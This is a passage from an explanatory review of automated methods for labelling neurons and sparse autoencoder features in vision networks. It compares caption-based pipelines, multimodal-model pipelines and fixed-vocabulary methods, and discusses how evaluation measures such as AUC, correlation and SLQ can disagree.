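1. Crop the neuron's top images to the regions where it is active, and add the crops to the probing dataset.
2. Take the images and crops with the highest average activation, and caption each one with BLIP.
3. Have GPT-3.5 summarise the captions into five candidate descriptions.
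4. Generate ten pictures of each candidate with Stable Diffusion, run all 50 through the network, and choose the candidate that scores best.

To crop an image, the pipeline first has to decide which positions in the feature map count as active. It uses Otsu's method, a standard way of separating the bright part of a picture from the dark part, which picks the cut-off that maximises

$$W_b\, W_f\, (\mu_b - \mu_f)^2.$$

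Here $W_b$ and $W_f$ are the shares of positions below and above the cut-off, and $\mu_b$ and $\mu_f$ are their average activations. The pipeline then draws a rectangle around each active region and cuts the largest ones out of the original image, skipping any that overlap too much with an earlier crop. (The paper gives the overlap limit as an IoU of 4. An IoU cannot exceed 1, so this is presumably a misprint. Taken literally, it would let every crop through.)

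Bai and colleagues then choose the activating set from the crops and full images together. Including crops partly corrects the problem caused by averaging the feature map, because an object in one corner of a photograph fills most of its crop and should produce a higher average there. They keep the full images because some neurons respond to a whole scene. For one neuron, the crops showed only the colour blue, while the full images showed that the blue things were aquatic.

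GPT-3.5 first shortens each caption, following an instruction to delete unnecessary details. It then summarises the shortened captions in a label of one to five words that covers "most, not necessarily all" of what they share. The prompt includes two examples with answers written by people, such as "multicolored textiles" for five captions about fabrics and backgrounds. The summary is important because a single caption can be too specific. When Bai and colleagues used single captions as candidates, a neuron for the colour orange was labelled "pile of oranges", which was true of only one image.

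In the last step, the pipeline ranks the 50 generated pictures by how strongly they activate the neuron. It then compares the five candidate descriptions by the squared ranks of their five best pictures, giving the best candidate 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 0. It multiplies each candidate's points by the average CLIP similarity between that candidate's generated pictures and the original activating images, and selects the candidate with the highest product.

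Human raters gave the resulting labels an average of 3.97 out of 5, compared with 3.84 when the pipeline kept GPT-3.5's first candidate, so the label depends mostly on the captions and the summary. The process takes about 39 seconds per neuron on one graphics card, or nearly a day for a layer of 2,000 neurons.

### What happens to the carton neuron

Suppose Describe-and-Dissect starts with ten top images, nine of cats in cartons and one of an empty carton.

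Cropping removes things next to the active region, such as a sofa or a person. It usually leaves the cat in, because the cat is inside the box and so inside most rectangles drawn around it. The rectangles are also coarse in late layers. With a 7 by 7 feature map, one position covers a seventh of the picture's width. A few crops may show only the side of the box, but BLIP might then describe it as a plain brown surface. One of the example captions in the GPT-3.5 prompt reads "a beige background with a rough texture of linen".

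Captioning loses more information. BLIP receives a picture with no indication of where the neuron was active or how strongly. It may caption an image "a cat sitting in a cardboard box" or "a cat looking at the camera", and the second caption leaves later steps with no record of the box in that image. Something similar seems to have happened with a neuron that probably responds to animal ears, whose label described the animals as resting and left out the ears. For another neuron, the pipeline missed a pattern of lines because the lines were part of natural scenes. Bai and colleagues also expect captioning to lose information about contrast and spatial arrangement.

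When BLIP-2, a newer captioner, replaced BLIP, the final labels were mostly close to the originals, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.87. For some early-layer neurons, though, BLIP-2 missed simple visual features that BLIP had described.

Summarising can then discard the one useful image. The empty carton is the only evidence that the cats are incidental, but its caption differs from the others, and GPT-3.5 is told to find only what most of the captions share. It could reasonably return "cats in boxes", "cats", "curious pets", "cats resting indoors" and "playful cats". The last step can only choose from these five, so it cannot select "cardboard boxes", however strongly the neuron would respond to one.

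A better language model might keep more, but Bai and colleagues' test of GPT-4 Turbo is weak evidence of how much it would help in general. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo on 26 output neurons raised the average similarity between the labels and the true class names from 0.64 to 0.76. GPT-3.5 also averaged 0.76 over the whole layer of 1,000 neurons, so it must have done unusually badly on those 26.

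Now suppose GPT-3.5 does propose "cardboard boxes". Generated pictures of cats on their own barely activate the neuron, so "cats" drops out. Pictures of boxes and pictures of cats in boxes both activate it, with "cardboard boxes" ranking first for 4 points and "cats in boxes" getting 3. The original images are full of cats, so they look more like the pictures of cats in boxes. If the similarities are 0.60 for "cardboard boxes" and 0.85 for "cats in boxes", the products are 2.40 and 2.55, and "cats in boxes" wins even though plain boxes activated the neuron more. Multiplying by similarity favours labels that match the original activating images, which are the source of the confounder.

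For typical neurons, this choice of score matters little. Bai and colleagues also tried scoring by activation ranks alone, and the formulas' average human ratings differed by at most 0.04. But the raters judged the labels against the top images, so they would have had no reason to object to the cats.

### Keeping the images that resemble each other

Hoang and colleagues left out the captions. Their method takes the 50 images that activate a neuron most and keeps 36 that resemble each other. It looks for the group of 36 in which the largest distance between any two images' CLIP vectors is as small as possible.

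The filter is meant for polysemantic neurons. If a neuron responds to both cellphones and rulers, its top images have no common subject, and a model asked for one will either give a vague answer or none. Removing the minority subject lets the model answer, but the label then covers only part of what the neuron does. A group of 36 images also can't always be limited to one subject. If the top 50 were split evenly between cellphones and rulers, any 36 of them would include at least 11 of each.

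Other methods are designed to keep all the subjects. One version of Bai and colleagues' pipeline returns several of the five candidates as labels, leaving out near-duplicates. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) sorts the activating images into clusters and labels each cluster separately, though it takes the labels from a fixed vocabulary.

The filter could make the carton neuron harder to label correctly. If 40 of the top 50 images show cats in cartons and ten show empty cartons, the 36 images that resemble each other most will probably all have cats in them. The method would then have discarded the images of empty cartons, which could have corrected the label.

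Hoang and colleagues shrink the 36 images, arrange them in a single grid and ask GPT-4V for the visual concept they share. The grid keeps costs down and suits models that accept only one image. The prompt also lists bad answers from earlier trials, such as "this image features a variety of objects in different settings". GPT-4V sometimes refused to answer, mostly when the images had no obvious common subject, which was another reason to filter the images first.

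Some labels for output neurons show what can still go wrong. The neurons for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads all got the label "sharks". The neuron for tench, a freshwater fish, got "people holding fish", presumably because anglers often pose with their catch. GPT-4V described those pictures correctly, and the label may even be right about the neuron if the network learned to rely on the anglers. We can't tell from the grid because it contains too few pictures of tench without people.

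The method therefore tests each label on generated images. A language model, LLaMA 2, names a broader category for the concept and then five other members of that category. For "golden retriever", one alternative could be another dog breed, such as "pembroke". LLaMA 2 then writes captions for pictures that contain the concept but not the alternative, and vice versa. An image generator produces 50 pictures of each kind. The score is the AUC of the neuron's activations on these two sets. The label "nfl team merchandise" scored 0.984, with tennis merchandise among the alternatives.

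Close alternatives make the test harder to pass. Pictures of pembrokes might activate a neuron for golden retrievers more strongly than pictures of cats or horses do, so testing against random images would make "pembroke" look like a good label. But the result depends on which alternatives the language model proposes. If "cats in boxes" were tested on the carton neuron, it would score close to 0.5 against "dogs in boxes", which would expose the mistake, but close to 1 against "cats in baskets", which would seem to confirm the wrong label. Hoang and colleagues don't use the score to improve the label, but leave that for future work.

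### Showing the images directly to a model

Many pipelines from 2025 and 2026 are simpler and use a multimodal model to name what a handful of top images share. An early example is *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024), which used the top five images of each sparse autoencoder feature. *NeurFlow* (2025) similarly uses a multimodal model to identify the features common to a set of similar images.

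The wording of the prompt affects the kind of label the model returns. Bouanani and colleagues show a model from the InternVL family nine images and ask for exactly three concepts that all nine share, each in at most four words. This suits the carton neuron fairly well, because the answer can include both "cat" and "cardboard box", and a later step can choose between them. *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025) supplies each image with its caption and requires exactly one phrase, so for the carton neuron the model would have to choose between the two concepts or combine them.

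A model that must describe a neuron's top images will do so even when they have no common subject. *DUNE* (2026) avoids this by telling the model that the images may be incoherent. It shows the model a grid of the top nine images for each of two neurons and has it describe both grids and choose the more coherent one. In one case, InternVL3 described the first grid as "small dogs" and called the second incoherent, listing a fish, a roof, a puppy and several other things.

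Giving images directly to a multimodal model avoids the losses from captioning and summarising, but it has not made captions obsolete. When Bai and colleagues replaced BLIP and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, which accepts images as input, many labels were similar and some were worse, though they judged this only from examples. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) compared the two approaches on images with the inactive regions masked out. One pipeline described each masked image separately and then summarised the descriptions. The other gave the masked images together to Qwen3-VL, a recent multimodal model. For a feature that responds to Big Ben, the first produced "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire" and the second produced "no common characteristic".

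The pipeline with separate descriptions found a concept far more often in every layer tested. This is an advantage only if the concepts are right, since a pipeline that always returned a concept would also score well. Still, the Big Ben example suggests a weakness in direct reading. Masking leaves fragments of a picture, which may be easier to recognise one at a time.

In *AnyBottle* (2026), the model that writes the label works from a text summary of the top four images because the images themselves do not fit into its context window, the amount of input it can process at once.

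Captions can also carry information that a plain grid of images lacks. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) captions small image patches and gives a language model each caption with the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The language model can then take into account which patches activated the neuron more, whereas GPT-3.5 in Describe-and-Dissect gets only the captions. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which describes neurons in the visual system of monkeys, addresses the loss of visual detail by using long captions and asking the language model to state the size, position, orientation and colours of whatever activates the neuron, and its contrast with the background.

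## Whether generated descriptions fit neurons better than a fixed vocabulary

A generated description can be more detailed than any word on a list and still predict less accurately when the neuron activates. Most of the evidence compares Describe-and-Dissect, which writes its labels, with CLIP-Dissect, which picks a word from a list. People who look at a neuron's top images clearly prefer the written labels, but tests on newly generated pictures mostly favour the words from the list. The results differ because researchers measure a label's fit in different ways.

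### How to measure whether a label fits

Only output neurons have a known correct label, so researchers need another way to judge the labels of other neurons.

One way to test a label is to show people the neuron's top images and ask how well the label describes them. This only tests whether the label fits those images. If they all show cats in cartons, people will probably prefer "cats in cartons" to "cartons", even if the neuron responds just as strongly to an empty carton. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) warn in *CoSy* that such studies can mislead because the top images show only a neuron's strongest responses.

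Comparing labels with descriptions that people wrote earlier is no more reliable. When Bai and colleagues did this with the human descriptions that MILAN's developers had collected, labelling every neuron "depictions" scored better than any labelling method.

CoSy tests the neuron itself, using new pictures of whatever the label describes:

1. Generate pictures from the label with a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion XL.
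2. Run them through the network, along with a control set of ordinary photographs of many different things.
3. Compare the neuron's activations on the generated pictures with its activations on the control photographs.

The comparison uses either the AUC or the mean activation difference, which is

$$\frac{\text{average on generated pictures} - \text{average on control photographs}}{\text{standard deviation on control photographs}}.$$

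Suppose the carton neuron's activations average 0.2 on the control photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 1.4 on generated pictures of cartons. The mean difference is then (1.4 − 0.2)/0.3, or 4. If the generated pictures averaged 2.8 instead, the mean difference would rise to almost 9. The AUC would hardly change, because nearly every generated picture already activated the neuron more than nearly every control photograph did.

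Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on output neurons. In ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and a mean difference of 6.46, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for randomly chosen class names. They also found that neurons respond slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to photographs of the same class.

So CoSy can distinguish a correct label from a random one, but it can also give high scores to poor labels. In an example from Zaigrajew and colleagues, the label "tank" has an AUC of 1.00 for one neuron, but CLIP-Dissect's label, "furnished", still gets 0.97, and "bear", chosen by another list-based method, gets 0.96. Most control photographs barely activate a given neuron, so pictures that activate it only moderately can still rank above nearly all of them.

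*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* uses a stricter test called the activation rate, which is the share of generated pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probing images do. For one neuron, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for the beards and 98% for the coat.

Bouanani and colleagues use a related measure, diffusion mean activation, which is the neuron's average activation on the generated pictures divided by its highest activation on any probing image. A score of 40% means that pictures generated from the label activate the neuron, on average, 40% as strongly as the best real image does. The measure uses no control photographs, so a neuron that responds to almost everything would score well with almost any label.

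All these tests need a generator that can draw what the label describes. Bouanani and colleagues had no such generator for close-up photographs of skin, so they could not run the tests on those images. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* tested a network trained on satellite images, and the generated pictures differed visibly from the real ones in perspective and texture. CLIP-Dissect's activation rate was 43% on that network and 57% on one trained on ordinary scenes. Worse labels may explain some of the difference, but bad labels and bad pictures can both lower the activation rate, so the rate alone cannot be used to tell them apart.

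Pictures generated from a label also can't show that the label is too narrow. The carton neuron would respond to every picture of "cats in cartons", so the label would pass the test.

Simulation correlation uses real photographs instead. A model such as SigLIP, which works much like CLIP, scores how well the label fits each photograph in a large collection. These scores are then correlated with the neuron's activations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The collection includes empty cartons, so the label "cats in cartons" would have a lower correlation because it misses them.

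Even the right label gets a low correlation if SigLIP recognises it poorly. Most photographs in a large collection also have nothing to do with the neuron, and random variation in their scores pulls the correlation towards zero.

### Evidence for generated labels

Bai and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten images that most activate a neuron and four labels for it, one each from Describe-and-Dissect, CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and Network Dissection. The workers rated each label and picked the best one. The study covered 800 neurons from four layers of ResNet-50 and 200 from four layers of ResNet-18, with three workers per neuron. On average, workers picked the Describe-and-Dissect label more than twice as often as the label from the next-best method.

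That is a large margin, and Bai and colleagues had little reason to treat CLIP-Dissect unfairly, since two of them, Oikarinen and Weng, also developed it. But the task suits Describe-and-Dissect. The workers judged the labels against the top images that it works from, so mentioning a confounder in those images would have helped a label. A phrase of up to five words can also describe ten photographs more fully than one word can, even if the extra words aren't true of the neuron.

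Hoang and colleagues instead compared how varied the labels were. For the 512 CLIP neurons they had labeled with MILAN, they counted how often each word occurred in MILAN's labels and in the ones they generated with GPT-4V. "Text" occurred more than 175 times in MILAN's labels and about 50 times in GPT-4V's. GPT-4V also used more distinct words, and more words that occurred only once. Where MILAN's label was just "text", GPT-4V could often name the specific word the neuron responded to, or the kind of text, such as text from video games.

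This is weaker evidence for generated labels than it might seem. MILAN also generates its labels, so the comparison is between an older generative method and a newer one. More varied labels also aren't necessarily more accurate, since labels drawn at random from a dictionary would be the most varied.

Hoang and colleagues' other comparison comes closer to testing a fixed vocabulary. FALCON, a method that takes its words from the captions of a large image collection, found a concept for only 11 of the first 100 output neurons of a ResNet-50, while GPT-4V found one for 99. However, FALCON deliberately skips neurons classed as hard to interpret, and how many it skips depends on a threshold the user sets.

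### Evidence for words from a list

Zaigrajew and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect as baselines for their method, LINE. They ran CLIP-Dissect with its default list of 20,000 words, removing the networks' class names that earlier CoSy tests had added. Adding those names had raised CLIP-Dissect's scores.

The table gives the average over 100 neurons in a late layer of each network. Places365 is a collection of photographs of scenes. (In the paper, the correlations appear multiplied by ten, so an entry of 0.41 there means 0.041.)

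| Network and training images | AUC, CLIP-Dissect | AUC, Describe-and-Dissect | Correlation, CLIP-Dissect | Correlation, Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.057 |

(Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested two vision transformers, but a bug in the code of Describe-and-Dissect affects its results on those.)

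CLIP-Dissect has the higher AUC and mean activation difference in every row, while Describe-and-Dissect has the higher correlation in every row.

Scores vary so much from neuron to neuron that, with 100 neurons, an AUC gap of about 0.025 could easily be chance. The ResNet-50 gap on ImageNet therefore counts as a tie, but the ResNet-18 gap on ImageNet is clearly real. The two gaps on Places365 may be real, but the evidence is weaker. For correlation, ResNet-18 on ImageNet is a tie, and the other three gaps are too large to be chance.

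The correlations are also tiny. Even the highest, 0.066, means that the label accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in the neuron's activations. Describe-and-Dissect scores best on this measure, but its labels still predict very little across the whole image collection. Bouanani and colleagues report much higher correlations, around 0.24 for CLIP-Dissect, but these aren't directly comparable because they chose the most active units in each network, and half of their units were sparse autoencoder features.

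*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* also tests both methods as baselines on generated pictures. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average activation rate was 51.46% for Describe-and-Dissect, 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect with a list of 3,000 common words, and 55.16% for CLIP-Dissect with Broden's labels. CLIP-Dissect also scored higher for a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, at 56.90% or 58.32% depending on the list, compared with 53.12% for Describe-and-Dissect.

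The same tables compare labels for output neurons with the true class names. On the ImageNet network, the average CLIP similarity was 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.79 for CLIP-Dissect with either list. Although the tables give no margins of error and the differences are small, they all favor CLIP-Dissect.

The difference in layers does not explain why the crowd workers disagreed with these tests. The crowd study included earlier layers, where written labels might do better because neurons often respond to textures and patterns that are hard to name in one word. Describe-and-Dissect still did worse than the other methods when Zaigrajew and colleagues measured AUC in earlier layers.

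### Why the measures disagree

Two reasonable measures can rank the same labels differently. In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, ten show cartons, four of which have a cat inside. Another ten show other containers, such as baskets and jars, and 80 show neither. The carton neuron outputs 1 for every photograph with a carton and 0 for the rest. The example assumes that SigLIP is also perfect, giving 1 to every photograph that fits the label and 0 to the others, and that a generator asked for "containers" draws a carton half the time.

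| Label | Generated pictures that activate the neuron | Correlation on the 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| "cartons" | 100% | 1.00 |
| "cats in cartons" | 100% | 0.61 |
| "containers" | 50% | 0.67 |

Both measures give the correct label a perfect score, but they rank the other two differently. "Cats in cartons", which is too narrow, scores higher on generated pictures, while "containers", which is too broad, scores slightly higher on correlation. A test on generated pictures measures only how reliably the neuron responds when the label applies, whereas correlation also depends on how often the label applies when the neuron responds.

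Human raters rank the labels in a third way. If the top ten images all show cats in cartons, all three labels are true of every image, but most people would probably choose "cats in cartons" because it is the most complete.

Zaigrajew and colleagues think Describe-and-Dissect tends to write labels that are too broad, such as "various perched creatures". This would explain its low AUC and activation rate, as well as its higher correlation. They blame the cropping step, which can produce fragments that the captioner describes only vaguely. GPT-3.5's summary probably contributes too, since a broad phrase is the safest way to cover most of the captions. Crowd workers would have little reason to reject such a phrase, because it is true of all the images they see.

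Hoang and colleagues' labels for output neurons point to the same tendency, even without captions. GPT-4V wrote "reptiles" for the Komodo dragon neuron, "waterfowl" for the red merganser (a kind of duck) and "spiders" for the harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. FALCON's three words for the harvestman neuron included "harvestman". A model that looks for what a grid of pictures has in common may name only the broader group, even when a fixed list could contain the exact species name.

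This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of examples, and other differences between the methods may matter too. For example, SigLIP was trained on image captions, so it may score a natural phrase more reliably than an isolated word like "juvenile" or "attendees", which CLIP-Dissect chose for some neurons. That would raise the correlation for generated descriptions even if they were no more accurate.

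The measures also conflict when the labelling method stays the same. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared scores for neurons that LINE had labelled and found that AUC and mean activation difference were only weakly related to correlation scores. They add that neither AUC nor mean activation difference passes all the sanity checks that other researchers have since proposed for such measures, so a higher AUC alone is not enough to show that generated descriptions fit neurons better.

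### Adding generated labels to a list

A fixed vocabulary can also be combined with generated labels. Bouanani and colleagues started with the class names of ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and added labels that the multimodal model InternVL3 had written from the activating images. They then ran several labelling methods, including CLIP-Dissect, on the combined list. This is a cleaner test than comparing CLIP-Dissect with Describe-and-Dissect, because only the list changes.

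The evaluation covered 200 units from each of four sources: two convolutional networks and two sparse autoencoders. Adding the generated labels raised diffusion mean activation by a relative 8.01% on average. Across all methods and sources, the average rose from about 38.3% to 41.4%, or roughly three percentage points.

The original list was good enough for most units. The labelling methods chose a generated label for about 29% of the units and a class name for the rest. LINE similarly chose a label from a language model for 25% of neurons. If the units given class names kept their old labels, the whole gain came from the other 29%, which improved by around ten points on average.

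The gain also varied between sources. With CLIP-Dissect as the labelling method, the score rose from 31.1% to 36.4% for ResNet-50, but only from 33.4% to 34.2% for one of the sparse autoencoders.

For CLIP-Dissect, the average AUC also rose, from 0.84 to 0.86, and the average correlation rose from 0.237 to 0.248. Each of these gains is smaller than the reported margin of error, but every labelling method improved on both measures. A bias towards narrow or broad labels should have raised one measure at the expense of the other, so the rise in both suggests that some of the generated labels are better.

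Adding generated labels did not always help, even with a short original list, which should leave the most room for improvement. Bouanani and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model for skin images, with eight diagnoses as the original list and GPT-5.2 writing the new labels. The methods chose a generated label for at least 53 of the 64 units. Correlation rose for CLIP-Dissect, from 0.215 to 0.228, and for both versions of Bouanani and colleagues' own method. It fell for the other two methods, from 0.183 to 0.160 and from 0.140 to 0.129. These methods choose labels by how well they match the images according to a model like CLIP. A generated label describes the activating images closely, so it can easily score higher than the original labels without predicting the neuron's activations any better.

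## How the choice of activating images changes the description

A model bases its description of a neuron closely on the activating images, so it can describe the same neuron differently depending on which images it receives. The researcher decides which image collection to search, how many images to keep, how strongly they must activate the neuron, whether they should resemble each other, and whether to crop them.

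Bai and colleagues tested whether neurons with similar images get similar labels from Describe-and-Dissect. For 500 random pairs of output neurons, they computed the similarity between the two sets of top ten images and the similarity between the two labels. The correlation was 0.44, so image similarity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in label similarity (0.44² ≈ 0.19). This correlation doesn't measure how much the choice of images matters, because the neurons for two breeds of dog should have similar images and similar labels even if the method works perfectly. Measuring the effect of the choice requires keeping the neuron fixed and varying the images.

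### Chance and bias

An activating set can give the wrong impression by chance or because of the way the researcher chose it. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Of all the images that activate the carton neuron, 30% contain a cat, and the describing model writes "cats" whenever more than half of its images show one. If the researcher draws five activating images at random, the probability of a cat majority is

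$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{5-k} \approx 0.163.$$

So the label would be wrong about one time in six. With 20 images, a majority requires at least 11 of them to show cats, and the probability of a wrong label falls to 1.7%.

Now suppose the researcher uses only the strongest images, and 80% of those contain a cat, perhaps because people photograph their cats from close up and the carton fills more of the picture. The probability that most of the sampled images contain a cat is then 94.2% with five images and 99.7% with 20. A larger sample therefore makes the wrong label more likely here, although it reduces the effect of chance.

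Dunlap and colleagues tested how random errors in the image sets affect VisDiff, which describes the difference between two sets. They took the 50 hard pairs of sets from their benchmark and randomly swapped some images between the two sets in each pair. They call the sets 100% pure if no images are swapped and 0% pure if half are, which makes the two sets equivalent. Top-1 accuracy fell from 63% with pure sets to 49% at 40% purity, where 30% of the images are swapped.

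Swapping does fairly little damage because it weakens all candidate descriptions in the same proportion. At 40% purity, each candidate's AUC keeps, on average, 40% of its distance from 0.5. An AUC of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and an AUC of 0.8 becomes 0.62, so the better candidate still ranks first unless sampling noise reverses the order. Swapping also makes the proposer's task harder, because its captions come from mixed sets.

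Extra cats in the carton neuron's activating set would do more harm than random swaps, because they would raise the AUC of "cat" without changing that of "carton", and "cat" could then rank above "carton". VisDiff's robustness to random swaps is therefore little evidence of how well it would work with a confounder.

### A test on three kinds of images

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, a workshop paper, varied several of these choices one at a time. They used three collections:

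- SynthFace, which contains computer-generated faces and records attributes such as glasses and hair colour
- Hancock, which contains microscope images of tissue from people with head and neck cancer
- BigEarthNet, which contains satellite images from ten European countries

Meissen and colleagues labelled sparse autoencoder features instead of ordinary neurons. The features for the faces and satellite images came from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, and those for the tissue images came from UNI2, a model built for such images. They gave GPT-4.1 images that activate a feature and images that don't, and asked it to name the one visual concept found only in the activating images. For the faces, they repeated the tests with Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

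They scored the labels with semantic label quality (SLQ), a measure adapted from work on language models. GPT-4.1 is given a label and a set of new images, up to 100 that activate the feature and up to 100 that do not. It classifies each image by whether the concept is present, and the score measures how well these classifications match the activations. Any activation above zero counts, so a label must fit weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones to score well.

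The main score is SLQ-F1. F1 normally combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of activating images that get a "yes":

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Judging from the published numbers, Meissen and colleagues seem to calculate each quantity for the "no" answers too and report the averages. One poor label, "Old Wooden Interior Background", has a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.43, but applying the F1 formula to that precision and recall would give 0.64. The published values fit averaging if GPT-4.1 found an old wooden interior in 9 of 100 activating images and in none of the other 100. With this averaging, answering "yes" to everything gives an F1 of only 33%, and random guessing gives about 50%.

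### How many images to show

More images gave better labels in all three collections. The table shows the average SLQ-F1 over all features, in per cent, for labels written by GPT-4.1.

| Number of images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 57.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| 8 | 59.3 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| 16 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| 24 | 60.9 | 68.1 | 69.7 |

With one face, the labels were no better than guesses. A picture of a face shows hair, an expression, clothes and a background, and a single picture gives the model little basis for choosing between them. Eight images gave more than 80% of the total improvement in each collection, which is roughly what we would expect if the extra images were correcting for chance. The scores then levelled off between 60% and 70%, so most of the remaining errors must have other causes.

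Some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise, because the score depends on which new images GPT-4.1 judges. Meissen and colleagues repeated the evaluation five times and calculated the smallest difference they could reliably detect: 0.6 percentage points for the faces, 0.9 for the tissue images and 0.5 for the satellite images. These figures assume five evaluations of each setting. With only one, the same formula gives about 1.3 points for the faces. The formula does not account for random variation in which images are drawn for GPT-4.1 to write the label from.

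For VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues found that accuracy on the hard pairs improved up to 20 captions per set and then declined. They suggest that information gets lost in the middle of a long prompt. Drawing new samples and running the proposer again helped more, though the gains were small after three rounds. So 60 good images would probably work better split into three prompts of 20 than in a single prompt. This may be less true of models newer than the GPT-4 used in VisDiff, since results with GPT-4.1 were still improving slightly at 24 images.

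Methods that average the images instead of describing them don't have this problem. SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, represents a neuron by the average CLIP vector of its top images. On ImageNet, the average was stable by 30 images. But it still depends on what the top images contain, so if 80% of them show cats, the average will reflect the cats however many images are used.

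### How strongly the images should activate the feature

Most pipelines use the images with the highest activations. Meissen and colleagues tested this choice by drawing images at random from different parts of the activation range. In the table below, "strongest 10%" means the top tenth of the images that activate a feature, and the last two rows use only the images with the very highest activations.

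| Activating images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 90% | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Strongest 60% | 61.2 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| Strongest 50% | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Strongest 20% | 65.0 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| Strongest 10% | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Most extreme images | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| Mutually similar images from the top | 64.2 | 63.5 | 64.5 |

For the faces, more strongly activating images gave better labels, and the most extreme ones did only slightly worse than the best setting. For the tissue and satellite images, moderate ranges did best, although the exact range hardly mattered. The tissue scores for the strongest 90% and the strongest 60% differ by 1.1 points, barely more than the smallest detectable difference, and the satellite scores for the first three rows are about the same. Labels from the most extreme images did clearly worse, scoring about six points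 below the best range in both collections.

On average, 20 of the 512 face features are active for any one image, so a typical feature is active for about 4% of SynthFace's 75,801 training images, or about 3,000 images. The strongest 10% of those is about 300 images, while the 24 most extreme would be less than 1%.

Meissen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop. First, the most extreme images in real collections are often outliers. In their example, a tissue feature for hypochromasia (unusually pale staining) may activate most strongly on empty slides, which are pale but contain no tissue. A model that received only empty slides could reasonably label the feature "blank images", and more empty slides would only support that label. Second, the top images vary too little for the model to work out what all the activating images have in common. The computer-generated faces contain no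 such outliers, which may be why high activations worked well there.

SLQ may also contribute, because it counts every activation above zero and so favours labels written from images that cover much of the activation range. A researcher who cares only about a feature's strongest responses might prefer a different setting.

The choice of images mattered more than the choice of describing model. On the faces, narrowing the images from the strongest 90% to the strongest 10% raised the score by 5.6 points with GPT-4.1 and by 7.8 points with Qwen3-VL. The two models' scores never differed by more than 2.5 points on the same range. Qwen3-VL's labels scored higher than GPT-4.1's on the narrower ranges, although GPT-4.1 judged both.

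### Whether the images should resemble each other

The last row of the table tests the filter that Hoang and colleagues used, which keeps a group of similar images from among those with the highest activations. Meissen and colleagues report that it did worse than random selection from a suitable range. The filter probably didn't cause this, since the images with the highest activations did about as badly without it. Filtering changed the score by 0.1 points for the faces and the tissue images, and 0.5 points for the satellite images. The losses on the tissue and satellite images seem to come from starting with images whose activations are so high.

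The test may also understate the filter's benefit, because the filter is meant for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoder features tend to respond to a narrower range of things, so the filter has less to remove. Meissen and colleagues also added images that do not activate the feature, while Hoang and colleagues wrote their labels from activating images alone.

How the images were arranged changed the score by a few points, but no arrangement was best for every kind of image. Putting the activating images in one grid and the other images in a second grid worked best for the faces, scoring 59.9%, compared with 56.1% when GPT-4.1 received every image separately. For the tissue and satellite images, separate images scored 1.7 points higher than the two grids. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the faces all having the same position in the frame, which makes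 them easy for a model to compare in a grid, whereas tissue and satellite images have no common layout.

### What a high SLQ score can hide

To check SLQ, Meissen and colleagues used 14 face attributes with known names, such as "beard" and "mouth open". For each attribute, they trained a linear classifier on DINOv3's vectors and treated its output as the activation to explain. The generated labels had an average SLQ-F1 of 85.2%, compared with 88.2% for the true names. The true names don't reach 100% because the classifiers make mistakes.

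The pipeline can recover simple attributes, and SLQ gives high scores to labels that are close to the truth. But the average score can be high even when some labels are wrong. The pipeline labelled "red lipstick" as "Dark/Black Lipstick" and "dark hair" as "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". Glasses and beards are also easier to name than most sparse autoencoder features, whose labels scored much lower.

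Meissen and colleagues show with a short calculation that SLQ can also reward a confounder. Suppose a feature responds to cartons and the model labels it "cats". Let $c$ be the share of carton images that show a cat, and assume that the same share of cat images show a carton. Let $\phi$ be the ordinary F1 that the correct label would get, again assuming that precision and recall are equal. If the feature's errors have nothing to do with the cats, the wrong label gets

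$$F_1 \approx c \times \phi.$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $\phi = 0.9$, "cats" scores 0.72. A correct label for a less reliable feature could get the same score.

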